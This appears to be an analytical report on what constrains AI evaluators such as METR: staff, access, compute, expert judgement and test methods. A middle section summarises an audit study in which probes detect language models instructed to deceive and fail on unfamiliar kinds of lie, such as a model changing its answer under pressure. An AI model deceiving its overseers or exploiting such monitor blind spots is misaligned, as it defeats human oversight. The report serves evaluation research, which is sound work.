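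METR added a fairly steady three to five models a quarter. It made the last addition on 8 May, when it also warned about the suite's 16-hour limit, and had added nothing more by August. If the suite's range had been the only problem, one would expect this pattern, with METR adding models at its normal pace until the estimates stopped meaning much and then stopping.

The delays varied widely. METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and listed it the day it came out, 19 November 2025. It listed GPT-5.2, released in December, on 4 February, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 20 February. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the 228-task version of the suite at the end of January, shortly before GPT-5.2 was listed. METR may therefore have delayed the GPT-5.2 listing until the new tasks were ready, although a shortage of engineers could also explain the dates.

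Coverage is harder to calculate. METR had added seven new models in 2026 when it named three recent ones, including GPT-5.5, as missing, so it had covered at most seven out of ten. The true share is probably lower, because METR described the three as only some of the missing models.

METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity and to its priorities, which favour evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. It also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Once a model is public, METR publishes a time horizon if it has one it can stand behind. If a public model has no published time horizon, METR may therefore never have tested it, may still be testing it, or may not have trusted the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has three incompatible estimates, is in the last group.

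METR may also have tested one missing model, GPT-5.5, in another way. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it included the model in a trial of the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster.

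This measure is much less likely to saturate than a suite of tasks with a pass mark, because an agent can always make training a little faster, but it works poorly at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until METR checked carefully and found that their gains were random noise. The human cost is also very uncertain, because it is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model.

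Outsiders cannot tell how much of the pause after 8 May came from the suite, a shortage of staff or a change of plan, because each would leave the same gap in the list of time horizons. All three are plausible. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the organisation already preferred to assess whole companies periodically. Infobae reports that some of its staff were working on the study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR described its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 as a preliminary evaluation.

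METR could settle much of this by also publishing the date it started work on each notable model and, if there is no result, the reason. This would take very little staff time. Some reasons, such as a developer's refusal of access, would be awkward to publish, but even a category like "declined for reasons outside our control" would let readers distinguish a shortage of staff from a lack of access.

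### Measuring how far one resource can replace another

In the invented example, more computing can't replace a missing reviewer. But an evaluator can sometimes trade one resource for another, for instance by asking a model many more questions when the developer won't let anyone see its internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho propose a way to measure such trades by experiment. They use "audit" broadly to mean an outside check on a property of a model, such as whether it treats two groups of people equally.

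The researcher first chooses the property and a score for how well an auditor detects it. The auditor in these experiments is a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. It has three resources. Access (ℓ) is how much of the model it can see. At the lowest level it sees only the model's answer. Higher levels add the probabilities behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. Data (n) is the number of queries the auditor can make. Computing (p) is the probe's size, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

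The researcher then trains probes for every combination of the three, tries several designs and keeps the best score for each combination, P(ℓ, n, p). The last step is to trace all the combinations that perform equally well:

P(ℓ, n, p) = constant

Measuring the score at different numbers of queries and levels of access shows whether more queries would help. If 3,000 queries with little access produce as good a score as 100 queries with deep access, the auditor can substitute more queries for deeper access, or the reverse. If the score stays the same however many queries the auditor makes, something else is the constraint.

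Goyal and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of audit:

| Audit | Models audited | Queries | Size of the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does a model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | Data and computing |
| Did the developer swap the model's answer for another? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access |
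| Is a language model lying? | Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's predictions, so an auditor who can see enough of them doesn't need to know how the model produced them.

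The manipulation audit gave the opposite result. The dishonest developer responded to a query with the model's answer to a different query, chosen to look plausible. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the answer, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of how much data or computing it had. Access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 to the probe's score on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

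For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts in which a system prompt had told a language model either to be truthful or to deceive, and scored the probe as before. The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Adding one layer therefore improved the score more than using 30 times as much data. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral's model was the only one on which more data could make up for the missing layers.

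The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on others. For two of the models, scores were close to chance in a setting where the model changes its usual answer under pressure. More training data often lowered performance on new kinds of lie, probably because it fitted the probe more tightly to one kind. Someone who tested the value of data only on familiar lies would have recommended buying more.

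That result is also the best reason to be cautious about applying these exchange rates to frontier evaluations, where the model is always new. The experiments also require knowing the right answers in advance. Researchers can train a model to have a known fairness gap, but nobody knows for certain what a new frontier model can't do. The two sets of small classifiers took only five input features each, and the lie detection study used existing benchmark transcripts. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves don't represent all audits.

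Their scores may be too low or too high for a real auditor. Each is a lower bound on what is possible with the given resources, because a better probe might exist. But the curves show the best of 64 training attempts, picked by performance on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't know which attempt was best. The study also leaves out staff, time and task quality, the limits evaluators complain about most, though according to the study the method could include the length of an audit.

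An evaluator could test an older model whose abilities are well known, varying the token budget, the number of tasks and the hours of review to see when the conclusion starts to differ from the accepted one. AISI has already done this for one resource, the token budget. The answer might not hold for newer models, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test as models changed.

METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of what deeper access can add. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported that AI progress at the company was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was close to double, because it included Anthropic's unreleased models, according to Infobae. The difference is well within the margin of error. Much of the confidential evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put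 it together. Once METR was inside the company, its main difficulty was interpreting information rather than getting it.

### Five answers to the same question

People who work on evaluations have named at least five different limits. Their answers are compatible because they describe different people's work.

| Limit | Who named it | Work they described | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Beth Barnes of METR, summer 2026 | A well-funded evaluator's own research | Attracting applicants |
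| Access | A METR staff member, around 2024, and Lawrence Chan, July 2026 | Outside tests of unreleased models | Better terms from developers, for METR |
| Computing cost | The EvalEval Coalition, April 2026 | Public tests of AI agents, often by universities | Promoting its shared data format |
| Expert judgement | Esposito and Zhang, 2026 | Writing the hardest test items | Demand for the experts that micro1 supplies |
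| Tests and methods | Apollo Research, late 2024 | Safety evaluations in general | Support for building more of them |

The two statements from METR seem to conflict most directly. The staff member said that companies' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's shortage of capacity, especially for services that needed little work from METR, such as commenting on a company's test plans or placing one observer inside it. The staff member conceded that METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice, but rejected the idea that Anthropic was eager for outside evaluation and couldn't find anyone capable of it. Two years later, Barnes ranked the shortage of talent first.

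Both were probably right. By the summer of 2026 METR had examined the best internal models of four companies, which takes many more skilled people than reviewing a test plan. When access improved, staff became the tighter limit, just as access becomes the limit in the invented example once there are enough reviewers. The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it, because METR's ambitions also grew in that time.

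Chan disagrees with Barnes more sharply, because he spoke in the same month and about the same kind of evaluator. He told Axios that expensive benchmarks, short windows and limited connections all felt "downstream" of voluntary access. But a legal right of access seems unlikely to make benchmarks much cheaper. Chan's own estimate of what human baselines cost would be the same if every developer granted access. Developers might pay for better tests if the law made them prove that their models were safe, but that would result from the duty to prove safety, not from a right of access.

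The EvalEval Coalition's argument about cost, published by Hugging Face, applies mainly to groups that test public models and pay for their own tokens, so it doesn't contradict Barnes, whose organisation has free tokens and ample donations.

Hugging Face's own evidence also suggests that money isn't the only problem for the poorer groups. On two of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs. In the original version of one customer service test, an agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the airline tasks. Giving models more reasoning effort lowered their accuracy in most runs. A university with ten times the budget could repeat such tests until the averages were very precise, but it would still be measuring the wrong thing. The poorer groups need engineers who can repair the tests before they need more computing.

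Esposito and Zhang's claim about expert judgement concerns specialists who write very hard questions, while Barnes lacks permanent research staff. An evaluator could hire a hundred doctors by the hour and still lack research staff to interpret their answers.

Apollo Research's idea of an "evals gap" is broader than any of these. Apollo argued that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good tests exist and underestimate how long it takes to build more. Safety frameworks relied on tests that nobody had finished, and existing tests covered only a few of the ways a model might cause harm. A single good suite could take a small team several months to build. Apollo's example was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems that turned out to include many unclear or unsolvable ones, so skilled engineers had to sort through them by hand. Apollo expected the gap to widen because more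 capable models can do more things and need more complicated tests.

This is compatible with a shortage of staff or money, since Apollo thought that more people, time and funding could close the gap. Its critics objected, much like Barnett and Thiergart, that more resources would never produce a guaranteed upper bound. Defenders of the idea agree that evaluators can't give strict guarantees, but reply that they could learn to predict a range. A developer could then add safeguards whenever the top of a 95% range crossed a dangerous level. Evaluators would first have to learn how quickly better elicitation raises scores, which they could do only by trying it on many models and checking their predictions.

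Progress since then supports each side on different kinds of task. METR regained some of its ability to measure work that a program can check by using longer tasks, so money and effort helped there. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that depends on judgement. An evaluator testing coding may therefore lack task designers, while one testing research judgement may lack a method, which it can't get just by spending more.

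### Who is asking, and who is listening

An organisation's account of its own limits depends partly on its audience. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), written for donors, METR appealed for funding but also explained that frontier models could already complete many of its tasks. A reader could reasonably conclude that METR lacked money or that it lacked tasks. In an interview the following summer, which was partly a recruiting effort, Barnes instead stressed the need for people. The emphasis can mislead even if all these statements are true.

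Developers and evaluators each have a reason to blame the other. A company that would rather not admit outsiders can say that none are competent enough, and an evaluator with a backlog can say that developers are uncooperative. A record of requests would help show which limit applied. An evaluator that asked for three weeks and received one was limited by access, while one that turned down a three-week offer because everyone was busy was limited by staff.

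Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. METR had little to gain from warning that its best-known chart was unreliable above 16 hours, just as models were reaching that level. Chan had left METR before he spoke to Axios, so he wasn't raising money or recruiting for it, though former employees can still have loyalties and grievances. The EvalEval Coalition recommends its own data format as the best way to save money, which is a reason to check that recommendation separately. The coalition's cost figures come mostly from published papers, and anyone can recalculate them.

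How an organisation uses a new resource is better evidence of what limits it than what it says it needs. By mid-August 2026 METR had commitments well above the sum it had asked for, yet Barnes was still complaining of a shortage of people that summer. If METR's posts stay vacant through 2027 and the money goes unspent, her account will look right. If METR fills them and still publishes few results that developers or governments can use, the shortage was probably in tasks, methods or access.
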